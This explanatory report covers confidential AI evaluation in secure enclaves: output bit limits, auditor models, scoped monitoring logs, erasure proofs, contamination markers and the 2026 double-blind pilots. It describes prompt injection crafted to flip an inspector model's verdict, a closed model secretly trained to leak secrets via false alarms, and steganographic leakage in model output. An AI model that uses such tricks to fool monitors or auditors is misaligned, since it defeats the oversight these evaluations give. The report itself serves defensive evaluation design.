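Even an enclave that nobody could break into has to release the test's result, and it can't delete that result once it is outside. An enclave provides *input privacy*, which stops whoever runs a computation from seeing the data, but not *output privacy*, which stops whoever receives the result from working out the data behind it. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) draws this distinction.

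### Counting the bits

Limiting a report's size is one way to limit what it reveals. A *bit* is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a report with *N* possible values carries at most log₂ *N* bits.

| What leaves the enclave | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| One yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| A total score on 1,000 questions | 1,001 | About 10 bits |
| A yes or no every week for a year | 2⁵² | 52 bits |
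| 1,000 separate pass-or-fail marks | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 bits |
| 1,000 written answers of 500 characters, as plain text | – | 4 million bits |

In plain text, 1,000 bits hold 125 characters, about the length of a short test question. A dishonest program could therefore hide a whole question in the pattern of the marks, but only a single character in a total score.

This limit holds even if the inspector is careless or dishonest, provided a separate program blocks everything except the agreed values. Anyone who reads code can confirm that a few lines let through only "yes" or "no", even though nobody can predict every answer a language model might give.

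The count has to include everything an outsider can observe. An error message is a third possible answer, and a model's response time also carries information. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, note that longer answers take longer to generate, so the delay could reveal, for example, how many items two secret lists have in common. To prevent this, their system always generates the same number of tokens and then discards the padding.

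Bits also add up over repeated tests. An owner who sees a score after each attempt can gradually fit its model to a hidden test. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how short reports limit this. Results of *k* bits have at most 2ᵏ possible values, so they can lead the owner to at most 2ᵏ different models. If β is the chance of a misleading score for a model chosen without seeing any results, then for the model the owner ends up with:

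P(misleading score) ≤ 2ᵏ · β

If an evaluator draws 1,000 questions at random from a much larger pool, a standard inequality puts the chance of overstating a given model's accuracy by ten points or more at no more than two in a billion. After the owner has seen one total score, that limit rises to two in a million, and after two scores to 0.2%. After three it exceeds 100%, so the formula no longer guarantees anything. If the owner instead gets one yes-or-no answer a week, the limit passes 100% after 29 weeks. These are worst cases, and most owners would learn far less from the same scores.

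Dwork and colleagues also give a method that keeps a hidden test usable for longer. If the hidden data agree with the analyst's own data, the analyst learns only that they agree, which takes one bit, and otherwise receives a deliberately blurred figure.

However, the count doesn't measure how much the released information matters. As Dwork and colleagues point out, even a short output can reveal something about a single item in the data. If a company's most valuable secret is whether it uses a certain training technique, one bit is enough to reveal it.

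### What a short report costs the evaluator

A bomb-sniffing dog can report that a bag is safe without revealing what else is in it. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues use this example to show how little an inspector may need to disclose, but they also explain why people often demand more. A birth date cut out of a driving licence would not prove its owner's age, because the rest of the card makes the date believable.

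An evaluator has the same difficulty with a bare score. If a model passes 870 of 1,000 safety questions, the total doesn't show whether the 130 failures were all about biological weapons, or whether the grading program wrongly marked some harmless answers as failures. Separate scores for five subjects with 200 questions each would help show where the failures were and carry only 38 bits, but someone would still have to read the answers to find grading errors.

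The evaluator can often read the model's full answers safely, because the danger depends on who receives the report. The diagram of the 2026 double-blind pilot's general design shows only overall figures leaving the enclave, but Trask and colleagues report that the non-profit evaluator AVERI decrypted the full answers and had its staff judge them. This did not endanger the questions, since AVERI was the side trying to protect them. Google also revealed little, because customers who send a model questions see its answers anyway.

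Keeping the report short matters more when the result goes to the side that must not learn the secret, or when the inspector reads something that customers never see. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal calculations to find suppressed abilities or dangerous knowledge that a developer has not fully removed. These calculations contain far more data than a score and could expose trade secrets. The paper proposes a controlled exit that limits how much an evaluator can extract, but the measuring tools still need building and testing.

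*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a trial of this approach by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. Running GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, in an enclave made it about 7% slower in ordinary use and 33% slower with the tools for recording its internal signals. McCann-Sayles and Verma write for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform.

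### A capable model as the go-between

If only a short verdict may leave, whatever reaches that verdict has to understand the secret. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* that a capable language model can do this where cryptography can't yet. Secure multi-party computation needs a precise formula for the task. Comparing two bank balances is easy to write as a formula, but nobody knows how to write one for judging whether a company's internal records support its safety claims. A language model can attempt this from a plain English instruction, but running the model on encrypted data is still too slow.

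In the proposed *trusted capable model environment*, the two sides agree on a model, its instructions, and the permitted inputs and outputs. For example, a regulator might want to know whether a business stores its users' data safely. The model reads the business's code and can answer only "YES" or "NO", so the regulator never sees the code.

The model must retain nothing between runs, information must flow only along routes that both sides can verify, and the model must be trustworthy and good enough for the task. Shumailov and colleagues imagine an extreme version with the model built into a chip. Inspectors would X-ray the chip to compare it with its blueprints, put it in a cage that blocks radio signals, and switch it off to erase its memory. For now, Shumailov and colleagues would use enclaves.

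The researchers admit that their guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography. A mathematician can prove that a protocol computes a given formula, but an instruction in English may have no single correct interpretation. In their own test, they asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, to check whether each of 1,000 networks was coloured so that no two neighbouring points matched, and it was right only 35% of the time. Today's models are much stronger, and the task suited a language model poorly anyway, since a short program can do it perfectly. The researchers noticed that the model was better at writing such a program than at checking the colours itself.

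Duddu and He built a system of this kind and measured what it leaked. They used three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights and let other parties ask free-form questions about a private document. When the enclave was the only protection and the questions were designed to extract marked secrets, between 57% and 100% of the answers repeated a secret word for word.

The researchers then trained the models to resist such questions and had another model check each answer and rewrite it if necessary. The share fell to about 1%, although indirect questions still got secrets out of one model in 5% of cases. Checking took 8.6 seconds and rewriting another 29.4, compared with two or three seconds for the original answer. The judge that looked for paraphrased secrets was the same type of model as the checker, so both may have missed the same leaks. A strict yes-or-no output leaks at most one bit per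 run, even without these defences.

### Auditor in a box

*Auditor-in-a-Box* (2026) presents a working prototype of such an inspector. An open model runs in an enclave and follows a *plan* that both sides have signed. The plan specifies the inputs, every step and the outputs. Each step is either code, which both sides approve word for word, or an instruction to a named model.

In the worked example, a user lets an AI company learn one thing about her conversations with its chatbot:

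1. The user uploads a batch of her messages to the enclave.
2. The company submits its question, which is what percentage of the conversations are about work and what percentage are personal.
3. The program checks that the plan permits this question. If it doesn't, the question never runs.
4. The model sorts the conversations.
5. The program adds up the results, using rules that exclude personal details and original text and set a minimum group size of three.
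6. The company receives only the totals.

For 100 conversations, the number about work has 101 possible values, so the company learns less than seven bits.

The prototype runs in a real enclave, but its developers say the demonstration is not secure. Anyone can sign in as both parties and see both sets of data. Restarting the enclave may erase the plans and data, and nobody with a motive to defeat the system has tried to. The demonstration shows that the steps work together, but gives no evidence that they would withstand an attack.

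The developers also suggest using the box for repeated audits of AI companies. An evaluator would first work inside the company to learn which questions are worth asking, much as METR, an independent evaluation group, has placed a tester inside Anthropic. The evaluator would then turn one question, such as whether the company has used certain personal data in training, into a plan, and the box would report one bit a week. The evaluator would return periodically to confirm that the check was still connected to the company's real systems and to look for new questions.

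The human part of the audit would still depend on a confidentiality agreement.

### Logs that only the box can read

The same design offers a middle way between zero data retention and the logs that AI companies want for spotting misuse. *Auditor-in-a-Box* proposes that the company keep the logs but lose the ability to read them:

1. The program in the enclave creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one with its attestation report.
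2. The company encrypts each conversation with the public key and stores only the encrypted version.
3. To look for misuse, the company submits a question that the signed plan allows.
4. The program decrypts the logs inside the enclave, runs the question and releases only the agreed answer.

The private key never leaves the enclave in readable form, and only the same program on the same chip can recover it. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* (2026), which describes the same approach, adds that any change of scope needs new signatures from both sides, so a company that had agreed to search for bioweapons requests couldn't quietly start searching for political opinions.

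For an evaluator, this is better than an ordinary log but worse than deletion. The developers acknowledge that the logs still exist and could leak. If someone extracted the key from the chip years later, they could read every stored question. Unless the chatbot itself runs in an enclave, the company also handles each conversation in readable form before encrypting it, and the evaluator has to trust the company not to keep a copy.

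### When the inspector is wrong

A model may raise a false alarm, and the other side can't look at the secret to see that it was false. *Auditor-in-a-Box* therefore includes an appeals process, which relies on the accused party having evidence that would clear it. That party can correct a misleading detail in the data, such as a typo, and rerun the check, or it can propose a second question, for instance to show that an apparent reference to a public figure is really an internal product name. The program handles both kinds of appeal inside the enclave, under instructions that both sides have signed.

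A dishonest party could keep appealing until some small change defeated the check. To expose this, the program records every failed appeal in a public log and adds a summary of a few words for every successful one. But the summaries make the output larger. Five words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 can carry 66 bits, compared with 52 bits for a year of weekly yes-or-no answers. A fixed list of permitted reasons would reveal less.

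The developers believe that appeals can settle "basically any dispute", which is too optimistic. Nobody will appeal against a false all-clear, because the only party that knows it is false benefits from it. Their partial answer is to make the model more suspicious, since appeals can correct the extra false alarms.

A false all-clear may also be deliberate. The material under inspection can contain text written to influence the model's verdict, a technique called *prompt injection*. Open models are especially vulnerable, because a dishonest party can practise on its own copy until it finds wording that works. Shumailov and colleagues give this as a reason open models may not be the best choice, even though they are easier for both sides to inspect.

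*Auditor-in-a-Box* suggests several defences. The plan can approve multiple models and have the enclave pick one at random, so the same wording would have to fool all of them. Each side can also add a secret filter to detect manipulation. The other side can't practise against a filter it has never seen, but it has to let unknown code read its data. The developers would therefore let the filter read the data but not change it, and let it return only a few bits. Limiting which functions hidden code may use would give further protection. Someone caught cheating could also face a lawsuit.

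One reader of the post proposes using a closed model, which is harder to practise against. The other side might then worry that the model's maker had taught it to pass on secrets, perhaps by raising a false alarm whenever it saw a particular training technique. The reader replies that only a few bits could leak this way, and that a majority vote among five models from five countries would prevent it unless three of them colluded. The reader's more basic objection is that a party that chooses what to submit can tamper with it first. No output limit or choice of model can make up for false records. The reader would prefer to connect the box directly to the company's data centre.

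Short outputs limit how much of the secret a manipulated inspector can leak, but they don't protect the verdict. In a one-bit audit, an attacker who can change the bit controls the whole result, and the evaluator has nothing else to check it against.

### Whether agents share secrets in an enclave

Some designs, including the enclave bargaining in *NDAI Agreements*, put an agent on each side. The inspector's report then depends on what the other agent is willing to tell the inspector. In theory, an agent in a secure enclave should disclose everything. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested whether language models do this. They had expected models playing the board game Diplomacy to form more alliances when they could negotiate in a secure enclave, but had noticed that the models formed fewer and weaker ones.

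They had ten models play an inventor's agent, which had to answer a buyer's request for full technical details. Each model ran five times on every combination of ten inventions and four situations, for 2,000 runs in total. The agent learned whether it was in an enclave. In two of the situations, it also had to call an attestation tool, which reported success or failure. Another model scored how much of the secret each reply disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

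| Model | Told: no enclave | Told: enclave | Attestation passes | Attestation fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Grok 3 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Average of all ten | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

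All ten models disclosed less after a failed attestation than when they had only been told about the enclave. After a successful attestation, seven models disclosed more than when they had only been told about it, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 disclosed less. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash disclosed nothing in more than half of their runs with a successful attestation.

Bottazzi and Park did not use a real enclave for any run, and they invented the attestation results. They explain that a real enclave would have hidden the replies they needed to score. They also treat disclosure as a sign that the agent believes it is safe, but an agent may hold back for other reasons. The agent was instructed to weigh progress towards a deal against the risk of a leak, and a human negotiator might also reveal a secret in stages.

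A bare statement produced the rise from 0.30 to 0.45, which should worry anyone who sends an agent into an enclave. A dishonest host could make the same statement on an ordinary server. It could also fake the tool's reply, since the agent sees only text in its context and can't examine the chip. It would be safer for the owner's software to verify the attestation before giving the agent any secrets. The owner could then instruct the agent to answer fully, instead of leaving it to judge whether the enclave is real.

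## How anyone could check that no copy was kept

After a confidential test, an evaluator may want evidence that the agreed program ran and deleted the questions, and that the questions never went anywhere else. Attestation can support the first claim if the chip is sound and someone has read the code. It can't show the second, which is a *claim of absence* and much harder to establish.

Suppose a member of the evaluator's staff sends a question to the model through the owner's ordinary API a week before the test, to check that it is clearly worded. The enclave then runs as agreed, produces a genuine attestation report and destroys its keys. The report is accurate, but it covers only the enclave, and the owner may still have the question in a log.

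*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of treaty inspectors the same way. Inspectors would have to check that the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, in known data centres or hidden ones. The paper deals with thousands of chips running for months, which are difficult to hide. A copy of a test is easier to hide, because a thousand questions of 125 characters each take up 125 kilobytes and fit in an email.

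*Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2022) points out that cryptography can't enforce even the deletion rights in European and Californian law against a dishonest company, because a host can copy ordinary data without leaving a trace. The available checks can only make a hidden copy harder to keep or more likely to be found.

### An auditor who keeps coming back

An auditor with wide access to a company's systems can look for copies outside the enclave by searching logs and training data for the questions, tracing where the test software sends its data, and talking to the engineers. It has to return periodically, because one visit can't show what changes later. It also has to search carefully, because typing a secret question into the company's own search tool would create another copy.

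No auditor can read everything that enters and leaves a data centre, so it has to take samples. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices that hash all of this traffic. The auditor keeps the hashes and can later pick some at random. The operator must then produce the matching data for a private check. If the operator has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one of them.

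Sampling is much less likely to catch a single leaked question. If one record in a million were false, the same 3,200 checks would have about a 0.3% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would require about three million checks.

The design also depends on the monitored cables being the only way out of the building. Even then, a dishonest operator could hide information in the model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could escape this way, so 10,000 tokens of ordinary-looking text could carry one 125-character question. They have not yet tested the complete design.

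Another approach is to measure the electric current a chip draws and compare it with the work the operator has declared. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), such a monitor flagged every group of attempts to disguise hidden training and raised no alarm on ordinary text generation. According to the paper, a monitor that passes its trial cases can still miss other hidden work. This method might help an evaluator who fears the owner is secretly training on its questions, but saving a small file would hardly affect the current.

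People may be more useful than instruments for finding out whether a company kept a copy. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, partly because these need no new technology. An engineer who knows that the company kept the questions can report it whether the copy is in a log, on a laptop or on paper. This works less well when few people know or when they are loyal to the company, and it would probably fail if only one person had made a copy.

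### Making a device fill its memory

A *proof of secure erasure* fills all the space in which a device could keep a copy, so no one has to search for one. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) introduced the idea for small wireless sensors.

If a device has room for exactly ten digits, a verifier can test whether it has kept any old ones by sending it ten random digits and asking for them back. A device that has kept one old digit has room for only nine of the new ones and must guess the tenth, with a one in ten chance of being right. If it has kept three, the chance falls to one in a thousand. The device can't save space by compressing the new digits, because they are random.

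Returning all the data is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also give a shorter version:

1. The verifier sends as much random data as the device can hold.
2. The device writes the data over everything in its memory except a small built-in program that nobody can alter.
3. The device uses the last part of the data as a key to compute a checksum of the rest, and returns only the checksum.
4. The verifier computes the same checksum and compares the two.

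The key arrives last, so the device can't compute the checksum as the data comes in and discard the data. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds, and the fastest checksum took another 28 seconds.

To save more time, the device can compute the checksum over a random tenth of its memory. In their example, unwanted code occupies 1% of the memory's 5,120 blocks, each 128 bytes long. They put the chance of detecting it at 99.94%, although their formula gives about 99.4%. This may be good enough for finding malicious software, but a 125-character question fits in a single block, which the check would miss nine times out of ten.

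The proof assumes that the verifier knows exactly how much memory the device has, that nobody has altered the hardware, and that the device gets no outside help. The proof fails if the device can pass the calculation to another machine. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents versions that allow outside help as long as communication with the helper is relatively slow. The verifier times a series of replies to check that the device is not waiting for the helper.

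Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, were the first to compare such methods on the same equipment. They tried seven methods on three small devices, the largest of which had 440 kilobytes of memory. The methods were practical on these devices, but none was best in every setting. Their survey shows how hard it is to combine speed with a strong guarantee:

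- One method covers the whole memory and has a formal security proof, but its running time grows with the square of the memory size, so doubling the memory quadruples the work.
- A faster method guarantees the erasure of only one thirty-second of the memory.
- With 71 timed replies, a newer method guarantees the erasure of 90% of an 8-kilobyte memory, if the verifier accepts a one in a thousand chance of being fooled.

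A data centre violates most of these assumptions. Very fast connections let one machine hold data for another, and a single undeclared drive would defeat the proof. Filling one petabyte of storage by the original method would take about 22 hours over a link carrying 100 gigabits per second. The operator would also have to erase everything else on the machines, including the model and other customers' data. Erasure proofs are more realistic for a small, isolated machine that the two sides use only for evaluations. Even there, the proof could not rule out that someone had copied the data to another machine before the erasure.

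### Planted markers

An evaluator who can't find a copy of the questions may still be able to find its effects. If a developer has trained a model on the questions, the model may behave differently on them, and the evaluator can make this easier to detect by planting a marker beforehand.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, explain why the marker should be random. Suppose an evaluator picks one string of characters at random from 1,000 candidates and adds it to a question. It later measures how likely the model finds each of the 1,000 strings. A model that has never seen the marked question has no reason to prefer the string the evaluator picked. If *N* is the number of candidates and the evaluator makes an accusation only when its string ranks among the top *k*, then:

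P(false accusation) ≤ k/N

If the string comes first out of 1,000, the chance of a false accusation is at most 0.1%. But the evaluator needs the model's probabilities to rank the strings, and the owner may not provide them.

*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) detects whether a model was trained on a test using only the model's answers. The method adds one of eight phrases, such as "Trust your intuition", to a tenth of the questions in a multiple-choice test. Each phrase has its own randomly chosen answer letter, which the published answer key marks as correct wherever the phrase appears. A model trained on the test learns to choose those letters, whereas an untrained one with ten options to choose from would match any one phrase's letter only a tenth of the time.

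The researchers trained five models on a marked test for one pass. Four then matched all eight phrases and the fifth matched seven, while the clean versions matched at most one. A clean model would match seven or more by chance only 0.000073% of the time. In a separate demonstration, one pass over a test raised a model's score from 16.1% to 47.5%, so even brief training on leaked questions can be worth detecting.

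This low error rate protects innocent developers, but the method may miss some guilty ones. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may be able to remove the markers or their effects. The method also suits a published test better than a private one, because it relies on the developer training on the false answer key, and the log of an ordinary API test contains the model's own answers instead. A random string inside the question would appear in the log, but a developer who rewrote the questions would probably remove it.

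### Statistical tests without markers

*Membership inference* means trying to tell from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data, usually by measuring how well the model predicts the text. It can be used on questions that the evaluator has already sent out unmarked.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tried 18 such tests on the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. They compared texts from that data with similar texts from outside it. Given one of each, the best tests would score the training text higher about 68% of the time, averaged over the models and types of text, compared with 50% for guessing. Carefully selected mathematics problems were considerably easier to detect than other material, which is encouraging for detecting benchmark questions.

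Detecting training texts can work much better when they were used in the last stage of training. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-2 after further training on encyclopedia articles. Its method identified 66.3% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others, and 14.0% at a stricter setting that wrongly flagged 0.1%.

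Even the 1% setting could be informative for a whole benchmark. If the rates carried over to a set of 1,000 questions, the test would flag about 663 in a contaminated model and ten in a clean one. But researchers know these rates only because they know what was in the training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that nobody can put a reliable limit on false accusations against a commercial model with such a test. An outsider would have to know how the same model would have behaved without the questions, which would require training it again.

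A common substitute is to compare the suspect texts with newer ones that the model can't have seen. This can mislead, because newer texts may differ in subject or style. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, the scores of some tests moved by as much as 42 percentage points. A developer accused on such evidence could reasonably reply that the older questions are easier for its model.

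### Keeping some questions in reserve

An evaluator can avoid much of this problem by writing all its questions at once and choosing at random which ones to hold back. If a later model does much better on the used questions than on the held-back ones, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap.

If each group has 500 questions and a clean model answers 60% correctly, the model would score at least ten points higher on the used questions by chance in fewer than one in a thousand tests. It would score at least three points higher in about one in six, so the comparison can reveal heavy training on the questions but not a slight advantage. Schaeffer and colleagues found that training small models on up to ten copies of a test hardly changed their scores.

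The comparison can also miss a developer who used the old questions to write similar ones, since training on those could raise both scores equally. Once the evaluator sends the reserve questions through an ordinary API, the owner may have a copy of those too.

Like markers and membership tests, reserve questions can expose a copy only after a developer has used it in training. By then, the questions are no longer secret and the model's score may be inflated. A copy that sits in a log, or that an engineer reads for ideas, may have no detectable effect on any model. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that the developer deleted the questions, although the risk of detection may discourage the developer from training on them.

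### When someone disputes the result

Deleting everything makes a result hard to defend. If the owner says the grading program misread many of the answers, and the enclave has deleted those answers, neither side can show who is right. The traffic monitoring that Cankaya and colleagues propose has the opposite problem, because the operator must store all the data behind the hashes for as long as the agreement requires, including any test questions that passed through.

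Keeping hashes instead of content can reduce the conflict. The evaluator still has its questions and the owner still has its weights. If the record contains a hash of each, the two sides can bring the originals to a new enclave, confirm that they match the hashes and repeat the test, without either side keeping the other's secret. The second run may produce different answers unless it uses the same hardware, software version and random choices as the first, so the record should include these too.

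Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, works out such a record for public agencies that use a language model to help judge research proposals. The agency wants to hide the model and its scoring guide so that applicants can't write for the machine, but a rejected applicant needs some way to challenge the decision. In the proposed system:

1. The agency hashes the original proposal, removes hidden text and other suspicious content, and hashes the cleaned version. It also records what the cleaning found.
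2. An enclave loads the approved model and scoring guide, and its measurement shows which versions it loaded.
3. The model scores the proposal and explains its scores.
4. The enclave signs a bundle containing the hashes, the measurement, the time and the full output.
5. The agency puts the bundle in a log that nobody can change unnoticed, and a human panel makes the final decision.

An independent auditor could then investigate some complaints without seeing the model or the scoring guide.

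| Complaint | What the record can settle |
|---|---|
| The agency used the wrong model or scoring guide | Whether the measurement matches the approved versions |
| Someone changed the scores afterward | Whether the output matches the signed hash |
| The model read a different proposal | Whether the original file matches its hash, if someone still has the file |
| The model was biased or the scoring guide was unfair | Nothing |
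| Someone kept a copy of the proposal | Nothing |

Bicakci states that attestation can't show whether a judgement was fair or scientifically correct. The agency also has a conflict of interest if it maintains the list of approved versions, so he would prefer an independent body to do this. The paper describes a design but reports no trial of it.

The bundle does not fully protect the content either, because the model's written explanations may reveal much about the proposal. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the answers could be as sensitive as the questions, so the record would have to leave out the answers or limit who could read them.

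A log of signed results can also be incomplete. An agency could run the same proposal five times and record only the score it preferred, and the owner of an AI model could do the same with a safety test. The recorded result would pass every check. To rule out unrecorded runs, an auditor would again have to show that something did not happen.

Hashes can't settle a dispute if the originals are gone. An owner who dislikes a result could say that it no longer has the weights, and nobody can reconstruct them from a hash. A *sealed copy*, which only an approved program in an enclave can open, would let the dispute go ahead, but like an encrypted log, it would be exposed if someone extracted the key. The two sides could agree to destroy the key after a fixed appeal period, say 90 days. A longer period would allow more time to find mistakes, but also more time for someone to steal the key.

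## What confidential evaluations have shown in practice

Most published trials of confidential evaluation used models and questions that were already public. Only the 2026 pilots by Google DeepMind and its partners put a company's private model and an evaluator's private questions into the same enclave. The other trials measured things the pilots did not, such as how long people take to agree on a test and how much an enclave slows the test down.

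Shortly before the trials, *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarking, suggested running tests in an enclave as an alternative to relying on a trusted third party. Earlier enclaves had too little memory for large models, but according to the proposal, the newest graphics processors with enclave features had solved this problem.

### GPT-2 and five rows of data

OpenMined is a non-profit that develops PySyft, open-source software that lets organisations compute on data they don't share with each other. In 2024 it tried out a confidential evaluation with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. Anthropic supplied GPT-2 in place of its private models, and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and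 answers, in place of its private tests.

Each organisation kept its material on its own server, along with a *mock*, an invented version in the same format. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using only the mocks and submitted it with rules for how it could use the real material. Both organisations read and signed the code. Their servers then sent the model and the data over encrypted connections to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud that ran on an AMD CPU and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. After the researcher received the results, the enclave erased what was left and shut down.

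The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Participants spent 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%, waiting for the computers. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) says that running the evaluation took under two hours, but the two figures may cover different parts of the work.

A real test would probably take far longer than half an hour. The reviewers had five rows of public data and a public model, so a mistake would have done them no harm. Trask and colleagues also wanted to assess how long each organisation needed to get internal permission for the trial, but they give no figure. An evaluator with dangerous questions and a company with a valuable model would both need time to consult lawyers and security staff.

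The participants complained that the process showed them too much technical detail. They wanted something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which lets people see that a connection is secure without reading the certificates. The trial also left the model's internal structure visible to the researcher. This didn't matter with GPT-2, but a company would usually want to hide the structure of its own model.

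### A prototype without a graphics processor

A score is of limited use to customers if the company can give them a different model from the one the auditor tested. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that links the two:

1. If the model is too large for the enclave, an enclave first compresses it and signs a report linking the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed version.
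2. The developer and the auditor check the attestation of a new enclave. The developer sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends it the encrypted test.
3. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with a signed report that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test.
4. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave checks it against the log. Each answer comes with a report showing that it came from the audited model.

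The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which had no graphics processor. The researchers used the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and compressed it to 4 bits per weight to save memory. They gave it 500 questions from each of three public benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, summarising and toxicity. For comparison, they ran the same compressed model without an enclave on two ordinary machines, and the uncompressed model on a graphics processor.

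| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | No enclave, graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| General knowledge score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave reduced the prototype's speed by only about 10%, but it more than doubled the cost. Some of the machine's cores had to stay outside the enclave, so the researchers had to rent a larger machine. The lack of a graphics processor reduced speed much more, making the prototype about 110 times slower than the uncompressed model.

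The paper's summary puts the prototype's cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but its table shows that this ratio is for an ordinary four-core machine without an enclave. With the enclave, the ratio is about 48. A test of 500,000 tokens would then cost $29 instead of 60 cents, which hardly matters for an occasional audit. The delay is more of a problem, since the same test would take three days instead of 41 minutes.

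Schnabl and colleagues expected that a graphics processor with enclave features could reduce the overhead to about five times. Later measurements on such processors suggest that the overhead is lower than that.

The researchers attribute the compressed model's lower score on general knowledge to the compression and a shorter context, not to the enclave. But they also suggest that a developer could have the compressed version audited and then offer customers the full one. The signed report would prove that one came from the other, but not that they behave alike. Rounding a model's weights can even bring back knowledge that the model appeared to have unlearned. An auditor should therefore test the version that customers will use, which for a large model requires an enclave with graphics processors.

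### How the 2026 pilots worked

Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind evaluations of a private model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in August 2026. Two evaluators tested it separately. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used questions from MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

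AVERI's questions came from the reserve set of a safety benchmark called AILuminate, and no model had ever processed them. Until then, the questions had been protected by strict confidentiality contracts with the companies that supplied them. Even most members of the groups that designed the benchmark had not seen them.

Trask and colleagues ran the test on Google's cloud, in an enclave with an Intel main processor and one NVIDIA H100. PySyft handled the exchange between the two sides. The general procedure has seven steps:

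1. The owner gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers its questions and the code for the test. Both confirm that they want to go ahead.
2. One side starts an enclave and pays for it.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed report on the software it is running.
4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, each uploads a mock version of its model or test. The other side downloads the mock and uses it to develop its own code. They can skip this step if the model uses a standard interface.
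5. Each side uploads its real material and its code, with any secret passages blacked out for the other side.
6. A program called syft-restrict checks that the hidden passages use only functions from an approved list. Each side then reads the visible code and decides whether to approve it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side, or sides, they agreed on.

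The enclave then closes. Approval covers only specific code, so if the owner changed its code afterward, the evaluator would have to approve the new version.

Trask and colleagues mention that MLCommons had already used an enclave on Google's cloud to evaluate encrypted medical imaging models. They believe their own was the first enclave-based test to combine one organisation's leading private model with another's closed benchmark. "Leading" overstates the model's position, since Google already had newer and larger ones. But Google did put private weights into the enclave, and the evaluators put in questions that had to stay secret. Google's legal, security and engineering staff all worked on the arrangement, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

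### Where the pilots fell short of the design

Trask and colleagues list three gaps between the procedure and what they managed to do.

The first concerns the hidden code. Limiting it to approved functions works only if the owner builds its software from those functions, but Google's software for running Gemini also uses proprietary ones. Replacing them would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI therefore couldn't read all the code that handled its questions, and couldn't rely on syft-restrict to limit what the unread code could do. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.

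Some protection remained because the Gemini software communicated with the other programs through a type of connection that works only within one machine. A stray copy of a question would still have needed a way out of the enclave. But without inspecting all of the code, AVERI couldn't confirm that no way out existed.

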